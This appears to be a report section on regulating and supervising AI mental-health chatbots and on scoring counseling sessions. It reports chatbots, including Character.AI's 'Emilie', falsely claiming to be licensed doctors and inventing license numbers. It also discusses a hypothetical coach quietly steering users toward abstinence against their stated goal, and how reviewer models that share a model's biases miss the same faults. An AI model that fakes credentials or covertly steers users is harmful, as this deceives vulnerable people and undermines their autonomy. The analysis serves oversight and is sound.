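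### Pennsylvania v. Character Technologies

Pennsylvania tried to apply a licensing law written for people to AI chatbots. On May 1, 2026, it sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets users create and talk with chatbot characters. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) accuses the company of practicing medicine without a license.

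According to the complaint, a state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times. The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The chatbot brought up depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor."

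It then claimed to have a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and registration in Britain. When asked about Pennsylvania, it said it was also licensed there and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid Pennsylvania medical license number.

The state asked for an injunction. Under the Medical Practice Act, it does not have to show that the chatbot injured anyone, whereas a private plaintiff usually would. A harder question is whether a company practices medicine when software on its site plays a doctor. The state argues that Character Technologies does so by letting a character claim to be a licensed doctor while talking with the public.

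The problem extended beyond one company. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) describes a test by the news organization Spotlight PA, which drew up a list of ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. A reporter chose a ready-made doctor character or created one from a written description, then listed symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Chatbots on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all gave false Pennsylvania license numbers when prompted. Because the reporter sought out doctor characters, the test cannot show how often ordinary users receive such claims, but it does show that the claims were easy to obtain a month after the lawsuit.

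The lawsuit targets Emilie's claimed credentials rather than its influence on users, although a false license number could make a chatbot more persuasive, since people tend to defer to doctors. If Emilie had called itself a supportive friend and then spent an hour steering the investigator toward medication, the complaint would have lacked most of its evidence.

### A drinking coach outside the law

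Suppose a company turns the counselor's method from the drinking example into an app, calls it a wellness coach, and displays a notice that it is no substitute for clinical care. A user types that their drinking has got out of hand but that the evening drink is the best part of the day. The company has decided that users should stop drinking altogether, so the app reflects the first half of the sentence and ignores the second. It does this every evening for a month.

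Tennessee's law does not apply, because the company never claims that the app is a mental health professional. Colorado's law explicitly exempts coaching and goal setting, as long as the product does not diagnose or treat disorders and carries a clear notice. Exempt products are also not subject to the act's rule against implying a therapist's confidentiality, although ordinary law on deceptive advertising would still apply.

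The outcome in Nevada is less certain. The state's definition of professional care includes counseling people with alcohol use disorders, and a regulator might decide that the company specifically programmed the app to provide such counseling. The company would answer that human coaches help people drink less without a license. Nevada's protection for self-help products covers advertisements and statements about them, but it does not clearly permit a product that breaks the programming rule.

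In Rhode Island and Vermont, the outcome depends largely on whether the app treats a condition. A user who drinks more than they would like may have no disorder, and the app never checks. Illinois law is the most likely to apply to the company, since cutting out alcohol plausibly "improves" behavioral health. But Illinois exempts public self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, and it is unclear whether a conversation counts as "materials".

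In Utah, a product can be a mental health chatbot regardless of its label if its conversations resemble those with a therapist and a reasonable person would believe that it helps users manage or treat mental health conditions. The company must then disclose that the user is talking to AI, but it can keep pushing abstinence afterward. Even the promise to put users' health before profit would not prevent this, because the company may sincerely believe that abstinence is healthier.

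Without an exemption for coaching, these laws could cover meditation apps, habit trackers and perhaps a chatbot that suggests a walk. But the exemptions depend on diagnosis and marketing, which have little to do with how hard a product pushes its users. A company can qualify for most of them by changing how it describes its product, without changing any of the product's replies.

Where a ban applies, the user may turn to a licensed counselor who reflects the same half of the sentence. The ban would then have changed who steers the user without limiting the steering. The user might still be better off for other reasons, such as the counselor noticing signs of dangerous withdrawal.

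### Licensing the system itself

Some physicians and health policy scholars propose licensing clinical AI systems much as states license people. A system would have to pass an examination, work within a limited scope, and operate under monitoring at first, and it would lose its license if it performed badly. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would adopt part of this idea by letting an AI system qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs, if the state authorized it and federal regulators had cleared or approved it. The bill does not cover counseling.

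The examination is the most promising part of licensing for addressing steering. Examiners could have the system counsel simulated clients. They could present the same client twice, changing only whether the client wants to stop drinking or cut down, and check whether the system follows the client's goal each time. They can't test human applicants this cleanly, because a person would remember the first interview. A written test like the one counselors take would be nearly useless for a language model, which can recite the rule against imposing values and may have seen the questions in training.

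Such a test still has limits. If a system completes 300 independent test conversations without once pressing its own goal, examiners can be about 95% confident that its true rate of doing so is below 1%, because a system with a 1% rate would have about a 5% chance of such a clean record (0.99^300). But in a service with a million conversations a month, a rate just under 1% would mean almost 10,000 breaches. The estimate also assumes that real clients resemble the simulated ones, which may not be true of someone who talks with the app every night for a year.

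Updates are a bigger problem because a company can replace the model behind an AI coach overnight, or change its instructions or what it remembers about each user, whereas a counselor who passes an exam will be much the same person the next day. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. An exam passed a week earlier would not have revealed this, since the result applies only to the version and settings that examiners tested.

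Retesting software is fairly inexpensive, so regulators could require a new test after every significant change. They would have to define "significant" carefully, because a small edit to a system's instructions can change its behavior more than a new model does. Many coaching companies also rent their models from a larger developer and may not control when the model changes. A license would need to require the company to report changes, keep old versions available for comparison and return to the last approved version if a test fails. Utah's promise of "regular" testing is a weak form of these requirements.

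The other parts of licensing are harder to apply to AI systems. Monitored practice could mean limiting the system to a small number of users at first and having qualified people read a sample of conversations. A limited scope might allow the system to help users drink less but not to help them make decisions about marriage, though users will still bring up their marriages. Revocation would be unusually powerful because it could stop every copy at once, but it would also cut off every user, including people who relied on the system. The company could also return with a slightly different product unless the penalty also applied to the company.

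A license of this kind could limit steering better than a human counselor's license does, but only if the examination tests for steering. If the examination covered only crisis responses and medical facts, the same drinking coach would receive an official credential, and users would probably trust it more.

### Regulating the product as a medical device

The main alternative to licensing is regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that oversees drugs and medical devices. Software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA can then require evidence that the product is safe and effective, inspect the maker and seek a recall. FDA regulation suits software in some ways. The agency already regulates companies that sell one product to many people, and since 2022 federal law has let it approve a plan for certain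 future changes in advance, so not every update needs a new application.

Several states' laws already take FDA review into account. Rhode Island exempts AI tools that the FDA has cleared. Vermont lets professionals prescribe or recommend FDA-authorized products. Colorado also has an exemption, but only for products that do not diagnose or treat mental health disorders, so a product authorized to treat depression would apparently not qualify.

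Device regulation has much the same gap for coaching. Whether it covers a product depends largely on the intended use the maker describes, and federal law excludes software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle without any link to a disease. The drinking coach could avoid device regulation if its maker promised "healthier habits".

Effectiveness is also the wrong measure of steering. In a trial of the coach, the FDA would want to know whether users drank less without coming to harm. The coach might do better in that trial by reflecting back only users' reasons to stop. A user who had wanted to keep the evening drink would count as an improvement if they drank less. The agency could ask trials to record each user's own goal at the start and measure progress toward it, but a finding that a device works does not depend on who chose the goal.

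The FDA is better placed than a licensing board to check whether a product treats depression, while a board is used to considering a practitioner's conduct toward clients. Both agencies can be involved. Whichever regulator is in charge will need evidence from real conversations, and Illinois's 2025 act makes that evidence harder to gather because it has no exception for research. A later bill in the Illinois General Assembly proposed a limited exception.

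### Could free speech law limit these rules?

Rules against false claims are the most likely to survive a First Amendment challenge, because the amendment does not protect false or misleading advertising. A state can punish a company for a chatbot's invented license number without restricting anything else the chatbot discusses. Tennessee's law and most of Colorado's are fairly likely to survive for the same reason.

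Bans on the conversations themselves are more open to free-speech challenges. After *Chiles v. Salazar*, a state cannot easily treat talk therapy as mere conduct. It could still argue that the Constitution protects people and that a chatbot's output is nobody's speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of another case against Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that chatbot output is speech. Companies can respond that they choose how their systems reply, and that users have their own right to receive information. The Supreme Court has not settled the matter.

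If courts treat the output as speech, the bans have an advantage over the law in *Chiles* because they apply whatever the chatbot recommends, whether abstinence or moderation. But that neutrality may not be enough, as D.C. found in *Brokamp*. Even if a state finds better evidence of harm than D.C. had, it would have to explain why a less restrictive option, such as the disclosure and testing in Utah's law, would be inadequate.

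A rule against hidden steering might be easier to defend than a complete ban. It could require an AI coach to ask for the user's goal, show that goal on request, and tell the user if it is working toward a different one. The rule would not restrict any subject or opinion, so the drinking coach could still argue for abstinence if it did so openly.

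## Clinical supervision and its counterparts for AI

A licensing board rarely hears a counselor at work, but a clinical supervisor regularly discusses the counselor's cases and can correct mistakes. *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy* (Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues, 2025) lists three functions of supervision: controlling quality, maintaining and developing the counselor's skills, and making their practice more effective. A supervisor could address steering under any of these, but first has to find out about it.

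### What reaches the supervisor

Counselors mostly describe their cases from memory. Their notes will probably agree with what they say, since they wrote the notes themselves. A recording is much more useful. In the drinking example, it would let the supervisor hear the counselor respond only to what the client said about the harm.

Supervisors can also observe a session live. In "bug-in-the-eye" supervision, the supervisor types advice that appears on a monitor only the counselor can see. Others coach through an earpiece. But Cook, Welfare and Jones (2020) cite an earlier study in which counselors working toward a license relied on their own accounts about 80% of the time in supervision. Recordings and live observation each accounted for about 10%.

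Kühne, Maas and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical research in clinical supervision*, reviewed 15 studies and found that supervisors mostly discussed cases or gave feedback on the counselor's performance or on how patients were doing. Supervisors seldom used role play, which might correct one-sided reflection better. The supervisor could play the drinker, say that the evening drink is the best part of the day, and have the counselor practice responding to that half of the sentence.

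How quickly a client benefits from supervision depends on when the supervisor steps in. Snowdon, Leggat and Taylor (2017), in *Does clinical supervision of healthcare professionals improve effectiveness of care*, distinguish direct supervision, in which the supervisor is present and can change the care immediately, from debriefing after the patient has left. After a debriefing, a correction can reach the client only at the next session, and only if the counselor follows the supervisor's advice, so a client who has already agreed to stop drinking and ended counseling won't receive it.

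### What counselors leave out

Cook and colleagues asked 107 American counselors working toward a license whether they had kept any of 30 things from their current supervisor. Almost all (95.3%) had at least partly withheld something, and 53.3% had completely withheld at least one thing. They were most guarded about the supervisor. For example, 69.2% had held back some disagreement, and 22.4% had said nothing about a negative reaction to the supervisor's behavior or attitudes.

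The counselors surveyed were more open about clients. Two-thirds had fully disclosed their clinical mistakes, and only one participant had completely hidden them. Still, 45.8% had withheld at least part of what happened in an interaction with a client that went badly. Only about one in ten counselors who received the survey returned a usable response, so the exact percentages may not apply to other counselors.

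Trainees may not be fully candid with supervisors about their mistakes. *Contributory Factors to Self‐Disclosure in Clinical Supervision* (Apostol, Turner and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1996 study in which about 44% of trainee therapists withheld information about clinical mistakes. According to the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, 47% of supervisees in another study from that year admitted telling their supervisor, with moderate to high frequency, what the supervisor wanted to hear. Supervisees have reason to do both, because their supervisor often helps decide whether they qualify.

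These surveys all concern things that counselors noticed and chose not to mention. Selective reflection may be harder to bring into supervision because a counselor can do it without noticing. A completely honest supervisee could still report that the client decided to stop drinking, without realizing that selective reflection had influenced the decision. None of the 30 items in Cook and colleagues' survey covered pressing a goal on a client.

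Supervision also tends to end once a counselor is fully licensed. Every US state requires it before then, but in many places it is optional afterward. A counselor with a firm belief in abstinence could then practice for thirty years without discussing a single case with a supervisor.

### Does supervision improve counseling?

Schreyer and colleagues found 32 studies that measured the effects of supervision, and pooled results from 13 of them that had comparison groups. They reported the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores spread:

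g = J × (mean of supervised group − mean of comparison group) / pooled standard deviation

J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. A g of 0.47 for competence means the average therapist in the supervised group scored almost half a standard deviation above the average comparison therapist. If scores follow a bell curve, the average supervised therapist scored better than about 68% of the comparison group. For symptoms, a negative g favors supervision, because fewer symptoms are better.

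| Outcome | All comparisons, g (95% confidence interval) | Against no supervision | Against another form of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist's competence | 0.47 (−0.14 to 1.07) | 0.95 (0.14 to 1.76) | 0.12 (−0.54 to 0.78) |
| Therapeutic alliance | 0.52 (−0.24 to 1.27) | 1.12 (0.21 to 2.03) | 0.05 (−0.76 to 0.85) |
| Patients' symptoms | −0.24 (−0.48 to 0.00) | −0.28, not significant | −0.11, not significant |

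None of the overall effects was statistically significant, although the effect on symptoms came close. The interval for competence ranges from slight harm to a very large benefit.

Supervision had a much larger effect when compared with no supervision than with another form of supervision. This is unsurprising, because many trials compared two similar methods, such as live advice on a screen and feedback on a video afterward. When Schreyer and colleagues excluded trials with fewer than three supervision sessions, the effect on competence rose to 0.74 and became significant. But each of these smaller analyses of competence included only three or four comparisons, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for all three outcomes. Supervision probably improves therapists' skills, but the size of the improvement is unknown.

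Findings on how closely therapists follow a treatment manual, known as adherence, were mixed. Two controlled trials found no significant difference between forms of supervision, while several less rigorous studies found improvement. In one study, therapists were more likely to follow the manual in a session if their supervisor had been directive as well as supportive. A directive supervisor could use that influence to make a counselor ask what the client wants, or to pass on a personal belief that every heavy drinker should quit.

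Hardly any of this research measured steering, and the pooled outcomes are poor substitutes for it. Alliance questionnaires commonly ask whether client and therapist agree on goals, and a client who has adopted the therapist's goal will answer yes. Symptom scores can also improve regardless of who chose the goal.

A 2016 trial by Martino and colleagues comes closest, because it compared supervision focused on motivational interviewing with usual supervision. Kühne and colleagues report that counselors' competence increased more with the specialized supervision. Snowdon and colleagues found practically no difference in days of abstinence among 385 patients (a standardized difference of −0.06, where 0 means none). Even a better result would not have shown whether the counselors followed their clients' goals, because a client who wanted to cut down from four drinks a night to one, and did, would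 have had no days of abstinence.

The strongest evidence that supervision helps clients comes from *Clinical supervision* (Bambling, King and colleagues, 2006), a study of brief treatment for major depression. One group of therapists received supervision focused on the process of building an alliance with the client, another received supervision in alliance skills, and a third received none. Snowdon and colleagues calculated that patients' depression scores were 0.76 standard deviations better with process-focused supervision than with none, and 0.50 better with skills-focused supervision. Patients of supervised therapists were also more satisfied and less likely to drop out.

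Kühne and colleagues report that the alliance already differed between the groups after the first treatment session. By then the therapists had received only one supervision session, held before treatment began. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from preparing therapists well, and less from correcting mistakes later. The supervisors were also trying to improve the relationship, which is a different job from checking who chose the goal.

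Which supervisor a counselor has seems to make little difference to clients' symptoms. Whipple and colleagues (2020), in *Supervisor Variance in Psychotherapy Outcome in Routine Practice*, analyzed outcomes for 3,030 clients seen by 80 therapists under 39 supervisors at a university counseling center. Differences between supervisors explained less than 1% of the variation in client outcomes, which matched an earlier study. Supervision itself could still be useful, because all the supervisors might have helped about equally.

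### Clinicians who read transcripts

A text-based AI coach can keep a complete record of what it and the user wrote, so its supervisors don't have to rely on anyone's memory or candor.

| Form of supervision | Who could notice steering | How soon | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians read transcripts | Anyone who reads enough of the conversation | Minutes to months after a reply | They can contact the user and report the fault |
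| Clinicians approve replies | The clinician on duty | Before the user sees a reply | That reply |
| A second model reviews the first | The second model, and staff who read its warnings | Often within seconds | The system can block a reply or alert staff |
| Developers revise the model or its instructions | Developers, if reviewers or users report it | From the next version | All later conversations |

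Researchers at Dartmouth College used the first approach in a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built. The trial included 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders, and the 106 with access to Therabot improved more than those on a waiting list (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*). This is an easy comparison to beat because people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing yet.

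Trained staff reviewed all of Therabot's replies after they were sent, according to the National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. Staff contacted users 13 times to correct inappropriate replies and intervened another 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts. Hepburn, in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*, describes a separate model that detected signs of a crisis. When it found any, the app displayed a flashing button for emergency help, and a staff member called or texted the user.

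This took a lot of work. Nick Jacobson, the study's senior author, said in "Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?", a 2025 episode of the podcast *What's Your Problem?*, that he and some colleagues read every message during the first half of the trial. He usually got to each one within about an hour and did not sleep much.

By reading the conversations, the team found a problem that an automatic alert for suicidal language would have missed. A number of users had described symptoms of sexually transmitted infections and asked how to treat them, which the team had not expected. Therabot answered, although the team would have wanted it to send them to a doctor. Jacobson thought the advice was fairly reasonable, but the team contacted all of these users and told them to see a physician.

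The same readers could have noticed steering, but the published counts do not show whether they looked for it. Steering would have been easy to miss because a reply such as "It's more than you'd like" is acceptable by itself. To see a problem, a reader would have to remember that the user wanted only to cut down, and notice that the chatbot had not mentioned the pleasure of drinking for two weeks.

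Reading every reply is also hard for a large service. Therabot's users sent an average of 260 messages each. If a clinician took ten seconds to check each reply, the checks would take about 43 minutes per user. For a million users over four weeks, they would take about 720,000 hours, or the work of 4,500 full-time reviewers. A company could read a random sample instead. That would give it a good estimate of how often the coach steers people, but most affected users would never receive a correction.

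The review *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* found that only a few chatbots had continuing human oversight, and that most studies reported no monitoring while people were using the product. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* reports a trial of the chatbot Woebot in which researchers reviewed all of its AI-generated text after the trial ended. They found no failures of its predefined technical safeguards. A review at that stage can improve the next version, but it comes too late to change the participants' conversations.

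*Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* describes a pilot study of a chatbot used alongside group therapy. Therapists could monitor conversations and receive alerts about harmful content, but no alerts occurred. This is somewhat reassuring about self-harm and abuse, which the system checked for, but it is little evidence about whether the chatbot steered users.

Therabot was still available only in research studies in August 2026, according to Valley News (2026). When the trial results came out, Michael Heinz, the study's first author, said that no generative AI system was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health (Dartmouth, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, 2025).

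### Clinicians who approve replies

A clinician who approves each reply can stop a bad one before the user sees it. According to Valley News, Vermont's new law requires this kind of review for AI-generated mental health advice. Trained counselors similarly supervised the replies of a chatbot called VCounselor in real time throughout its sessions.

The main drawback of requiring a clinician to approve every reply is that the AI coach becomes less available. Therabot's users often wrote in the middle of the night, when they could not sleep. Such a coach could help them then only if a clinician were awake and not too busy. A clinician who has just approved two hundred acceptable replies will also probably read the next one less carefully.

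Even an attentive clinician may approve every reply in a one-sided conversation, because each reply is fine when read alone. Displaying the user's stated goal next to the proposed reply would help, as would a count of how often the coach has reflected the user's reasons for and against change. The clinician could then see, for example, that the coach had reflected reasons to stop drinking thirty times and reasons to continue only once. But a clinician who thinks the user should stop might still approve the next reply.

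### A second model as supervisor

A language model can check far more conversations than clinicians can, and can check each reply before it is sent. *First, Do No Harm* (Xu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) presents an AI supervisor for novice human counselors. Developers could apply the same approach to an AI coach.

The supervisor works in three steps. It finds the remark that breaks an ethical principle, classifies the mistake, and writes feedback that explains the risk and suggests a better response. The researchers express this as

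P(f, m, s | H) = P(s | H) × P(m | H, s) × P(f | H, s, m)

where H is the conversation, s the faulty remark, m the type of mistake and f the feedback. Each step depends on the one before, so if the supervisor picks the wrong remark, the explanation will probably be wrong as well.

This method works well for some kinds of steering. In one of the researchers' examples, a client from a collectivist culture feels guilty about their family and their personal goals, and the counselor replies, "You need to put yourself first." A reviewer can point to that sentence as imposing the counselor's values. But selective reflection may involve no faulty remark, so the reviewer would have to compare everything the client said with what the coach responded to and identify what it left unanswered.

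Xu and colleagues also had to create most of their training material, because real counseling records rarely have labels for ethical mistakes. They had a language model play novice counselors, each instructed to make one of 15 common mistakes or to set a good example. These counselors talked with simulated clients based on 106 cases, which produced 9,915 examples after cleaning. Real counselors do not consistently make one assigned mistake, so their errors may be harder to spot. In a small test of the finished system, psychology students felt more confident in all eight skills surveyed. This is encouraging but does not show that they steered clients less.

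The researchers used GPT-4o both to improve the supervisor's example feedback and to check it against criteria from clinical experts. Two licensed psychologists revised the examples that kept failing. This process saves a great deal of expert time, but a model may not detect mistakes that it tends to make itself.

The same risk applies when one model supervises another. Suppose an AI coach pushes its own goal in 20 of every 1,000 conversations. If a reviewing model misses 10% of those, 2 will go undetected. But if the two models have similar training and both treat abstinence as the obviously healthy choice, the reviewer might miss 80%, or 16. A third model with the same view would not help much.

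Developers can reduce this risk by using a different model as the reviewer and telling it what the user wants, so it does not have to decide which goal is healthier. Clinicians should also read some of the conversations the reviewer passed. If they read only the ones it flagged, they depend on it much as a human supervisor depends on a counselor's account. How many clinicians a company still needs depends on how accurately models can score whole conversations.

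### Revising the model

A human supervisor corrects one counselor at a time, and the counselor may slip back into old habits. Developers can change an AI coach for all its users at once. They can rewrite its instructions in minutes, or retrain it on better examples, which takes longer but changes the model itself.

Therabot's history shows how much training examples matter. The team trained an early version on conversations from online peer-support forums. When Jacobson told it that he felt depressed, it replied that it could hardly get out of bed and wanted its life to be over. The team then trained another version on videos used to teach psychotherapists. That version began by typing "mm hmm", and within about five exchanges it often traced the user's problems to their parents. The second result is more worrying as an example of steering users, because the model had learned from respectable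 professional material to push them toward a particular explanation of their lives.

The team eventually wrote its own dialogues, including both the patient's and the therapist's parts. A second team member reviewed each dialogue before the team used it to train the model. With these dialogues, about 90% of the model's replies met the team's standard, compared with about 10% for the version based on the videos. The team spent the next two years looking for risks, and whenever it found a fault in testing, it added examples of a better response.

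This process can correct steering, but it also gives the writers a lot of influence. If they always have the model therapist reflect the reasons to stop drinking, every user will get a coach that does the same. A second writer may not object if the whole team thinks abstinence is best. Training the coach to follow whatever goal the user states does not fully solve this either. Jacobson found that most models will help a user lose weight when asked, even if the user may have an eating disorder and is already dangerously thin. Here the examples have to show the coach openly refusing the goal, without quietly working toward another one.

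Privacy limits what developers can learn from real conversations. Heinz told Valley News that the team had never used study conversations for training, because this would require every participant's consent and removing names is not enough to make the records anonymous. Reviewers can still describe a fault and have someone write a new example of it, but this takes longer and may lose the details that made the fault hard to notice.

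A revision also doesn't help people whom the old version has already persuaded. Someone who gave up the evening drink after a month of one-sided reflections may never open the app again. Therabot's staff could contact the users who had received bad medical advice because they had only 106 people to look after. A company with a million users would first have to search its old transcripts to find out whom its coach had steered.

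## Scoring recorded counseling sessions

A supervisor with a recording has to decide what to listen for. For motivational interviewing, most researchers use the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code, or MITI. A trained coder follows its manual to score part of a session for fidelity, which means how closely and how skilfully the counselor followed the method. *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015) sets out the current rules.

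### From recording to scores

The coder listens to a random 20-minute segment. When Moyers and colleagues tried longer segments, coders lost concentration and had trouble forming an overall judgment. Before coding starts, someone has to name the session's change goal, such as drinking less, and the coder writes it on the form. The manual does not require the goal to be the client's.

The coder gives the segment four ratings from 1 to 5, starting each at 3 and moving up or down.

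| Rating | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Cultivating change talk | A consistent effort to strengthen what the client says in favor of the change goal |
| Softening sustain talk | A consistent effort to weaken what the client says against it |
| Partnership | Sharing power, so that the client's contributions substantially shape the session |
| Empathy | Understanding what the client means, including what the client has not yet said |

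The first two ratings nearly measure directive influence, but more of it earns a higher score. One sign of a 5 for cultivating change talk is that the counselor "shapes the client's language in favor of change" over several exchanges.

The coder also counts ten kinds of remark. Five are questions, neutral information, affirmations, simple reflections (which add little to the client's words) and complex reflections (which add meaning or emphasis). The other five deal more directly with pressure and choice.

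| Code | What the coder counts | An example from the manual, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | Open attempts to change the client's mind or behavior, or biased advice, with no stress on the client's freedom to decide | Telling clients they don't know how good life could be if they quit drinking |
| Persuade with permission | The same, after the client asks or agrees, or with a reminder that the client can ignore it | Saying that the choice is the client's, but staying in treatment would be good |
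| Confront | Arguing, correcting, shaming, warning or moralizing | Saying that most people who drink this much can never drink normally again |
| Emphasize autonomy | Remarks that leave the decision clearly with the client | Agreeing that nobody can force the client to stop |
| Seek collaboration | Genuine attempts to share power or reach agreement | Asking to share a concern about the client's plan to drink moderately |

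A coder who can't decide whether a counselor is persuading or giving neutral information must code it as information. The rule is meant to reserve the persuasion code for clear cases. A client's permission can cover several minutes of advice, and the counselor may ask for it after giving the advice. But a coder can lower the partnership rating if the counselor asks insincerely or doesn't wait for an answer.

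The coder then calculates six summary scores.

| Summary score | Formula | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | (Cultivating change talk + softening sustain talk) / 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Relational | (Partnership + empathy) / 2 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Complex reflections | Complex reflections / all reflections | 40% | 50% |
| Reflection-to-question ratio | All reflections / questions | 1:1 | 2:1 |
| MI-adherent total | Seek collaboration + affirm + emphasize autonomy | None set | None set |
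| MI-non-adherent total | Persuade + confront | None set | None set |

None of these formulas include persuasion with permission. The two totals have no thresholds because Moyers and colleagues had no data to set them with, so no number of persuasive or confrontational remarks automatically fails a session.

The existing thresholds are based on expert opinion. Moyers and colleagues acknowledge this and advise using the thresholds alongside other evidence, though they write that research supports keeping the two for reflections. Gates and colleagues point to several studies in which clients talked and behaved as motivational interviewing theory predicts even though their practitioners fell short of the thresholds.

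### Scoring the drinking session

Suppose a coder scores the session between the client who is unsure about cutting down and the counselor who has decided the client should stop. In 20 minutes of recording, the coder counts 12 simple reflections, 8 complex reflections and 10 questions.

Reflection-to-question ratio = (12 + 8) / 10 = 2.0

Complex reflections = 8 / (12 + 8) = 40%

The counselor meets the "good" threshold for the ratio and the "fair" threshold for complex reflections. Neither number depends on which half of the client's sentence the counselor reflected. "It's more than you'd like" and "You'd miss it" each count as one reflection, so a session with twenty reflections of the harm can score the same as one with ten of the harm and ten of the pleasure.

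The one-sided counselor gets higher ratings than the other counselor. A 5 for cultivating change talk and a 4 for softening sustain talk give a technical score of 4.5. Under the manual, counselors who explore both sides equally, in an exercise called a decisional balance, get low softening scores. A counselor who did this might get a 3 and a 2, for a technical score of 2.5, below fair. Yet this client had not decided what to do, and the second counselor left the decision open.

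This is a reasonable way to score MI, which is supposed to move toward a goal. Moyers and colleagues say the MITI has limited value when a counselor does not want to influence the client toward any particular goal, or when the client's task is to make a decision. They add that a counselor may score low in those sessions despite having made an appropriate choice. It becomes a problem if an employer or licensing board treats a high score as evidence that the counselor respected the client's goal.

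Partnership is the rating most likely to reveal the problem. A counselor who prescribes the goals should score near 1, and one who genuinely negotiates them should score near 5. But the counselor in the example never openly prescribes anything, and any discussion of goals may have happened outside the 20 minutes. A suspicious coder might give partnership a 3, but with a 4 for empathy, the relational score would still be 3.5, which counts as fair. A 2 for partnership would also pass if empathy got a 5.

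If another client arrived determined to stop drinking and had the same conversation, the scores would be identical, although this time the counselor would be helping with a goal the client chose.

Changing the goal on the coder's form would help only a little. If the form listed "cut down" as the goal, the counselor's reflections about the harm from drinking would still favor the change, because worrying about drinking is a reason both to cut down and to stop. The coder would notice a difference only where the two goals conflict, for example if the client said, "I could live with two a night," and the counselor let it pass.

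A better check would be to have clients write down what they want before the session, even if the answer is "I don't know yet", and give that to the coder. The coder could then mark the moments when the counselor worked toward something else. This would take a client a minute or two, but the MITI has no score for it, so one would have to be added.

Coders already use the MITI on conversations in which the goal comes from someone other than the person being interviewed. *Motivational interviewing may facilitate professional interactions with inspectees during environmental inspections* describes how coders at Sweden's Karolinska Institute used an earlier version, MITI 3.1, to score environmental inspectors' recorded conversations. MI may well make an inspection more pleasant, but the inspector is there to enforce the law, so a high score can't mean that the person under inspection chose the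 goal.

The manual also leaves out most of the client's side of the conversation. *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2*, a page from CASAA, the New Mexico research center behind the manual, says the system is too brief to measure client change talk. Longer coding systems do measure it. A completed MITI form therefore won't show whether the client talked increasingly about stopping drinking, or how often the counselor left remarks about its pleasures unanswered.

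### Do coders agree?

Coders agree well on questions and simple reflections but often poorly on pressure. Researchers usually measure agreement with an intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and anything below 0.40 counts as poor.

*Treatment fidelity in the Camden Weight Loss (CAMWEL) intervention* reports that, in a British weight-loss trial, one rater counted an average of 8.2 remarks per session that were non-adherent to motivational interviewing (MI), while another counted 4.8. Their agreement was 0.37. *Treatment Fidelity of a Nurse-Led Motivational Interviewing-Based Pre-Treatment in Pain Rehabilitation* (Mertens, Forsberg and colleagues, 2015) reports agreement of 0.41 on MI-non-adherent remarks and only 0.12 on adherent ones, compared with 0.96 on the number of questions.

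These studies used older versions of the MITI, which had a separate overall rating for supporting the client's autonomy that neither pair of raters could score reliably. The current version has no such rating, although coders still count remarks that emphasize autonomy. Another trial, *Testing implementation support for evidence-based programs in community settings*, dropped all the overall ratings from its analysis because raters disagreed too much. Using only the counts is understandable, but it removes the part of the MITI most likely to detect a counselor who imposes a goal.

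More training probably helps. The Karolinska coders train for 120 hours and score recordings together every week. They reached 0.79 on autonomy support but still only 0.58 on non-adherent remarks.

A single ratio can be misleading, as Mertens and colleagues show in their comparison of nurses using motivational interviewing (MI) with nurses giving ordinary education about chronic pain. The education nurses scored far better, averaging 3.53 reflections per question against 1.01 for the MI nurses, but one education nurse with unusually high ratios accounted for the result. The MI nurses made about twice as many reflections as the education nurses and asked about three times as many questions.

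### Counselors' ratings of themselves

Scoring would be much cheaper if counselors could do it themselves. Beckman, Lindqvist and colleagues tested this with 134 staff at Swedish institutions for young people with psychosocial problems and adults with substance use disorders (*Correspondence between practitioners’ self-assessment and independent motivational interviewing treatment integrity ratings*, 2022). After recording a 20-minute conversation, participants answered nine questions that matched the MITI, including whether they had used more reflections than questions. Independent coders then scored the recording.

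The self-ratings and the coders' scores were only weakly related. At the start, the correlation for empathy was 0.00 in one group and −0.01 in the other. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two scores rose perfectly in line. Of the 54 correlations Beckman and colleagues calculated over the year, only three were above 0.5.

Half the participants were assigned to monthly telephone supervision based on their MITI scores, and the rest to their institution's usual group supervision. Self-ratings became somewhat more accurate over time, but no more so in the telephone group. However, the supervisors never showed participants their self-ratings next to the coders' ratings, which would have been the obvious way to teach them to judge their own sessions. About 40% of participants also dropped out.

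Earlier research that Beckman and colleagues cite suggests that when counselors misjudge their own work, they mostly overrate it. If counselors can't tell whether they asked more questions than they offered reflections, they probably also can't tell which side of a client's ambivalence they kept reflecting.

### Feedback after training

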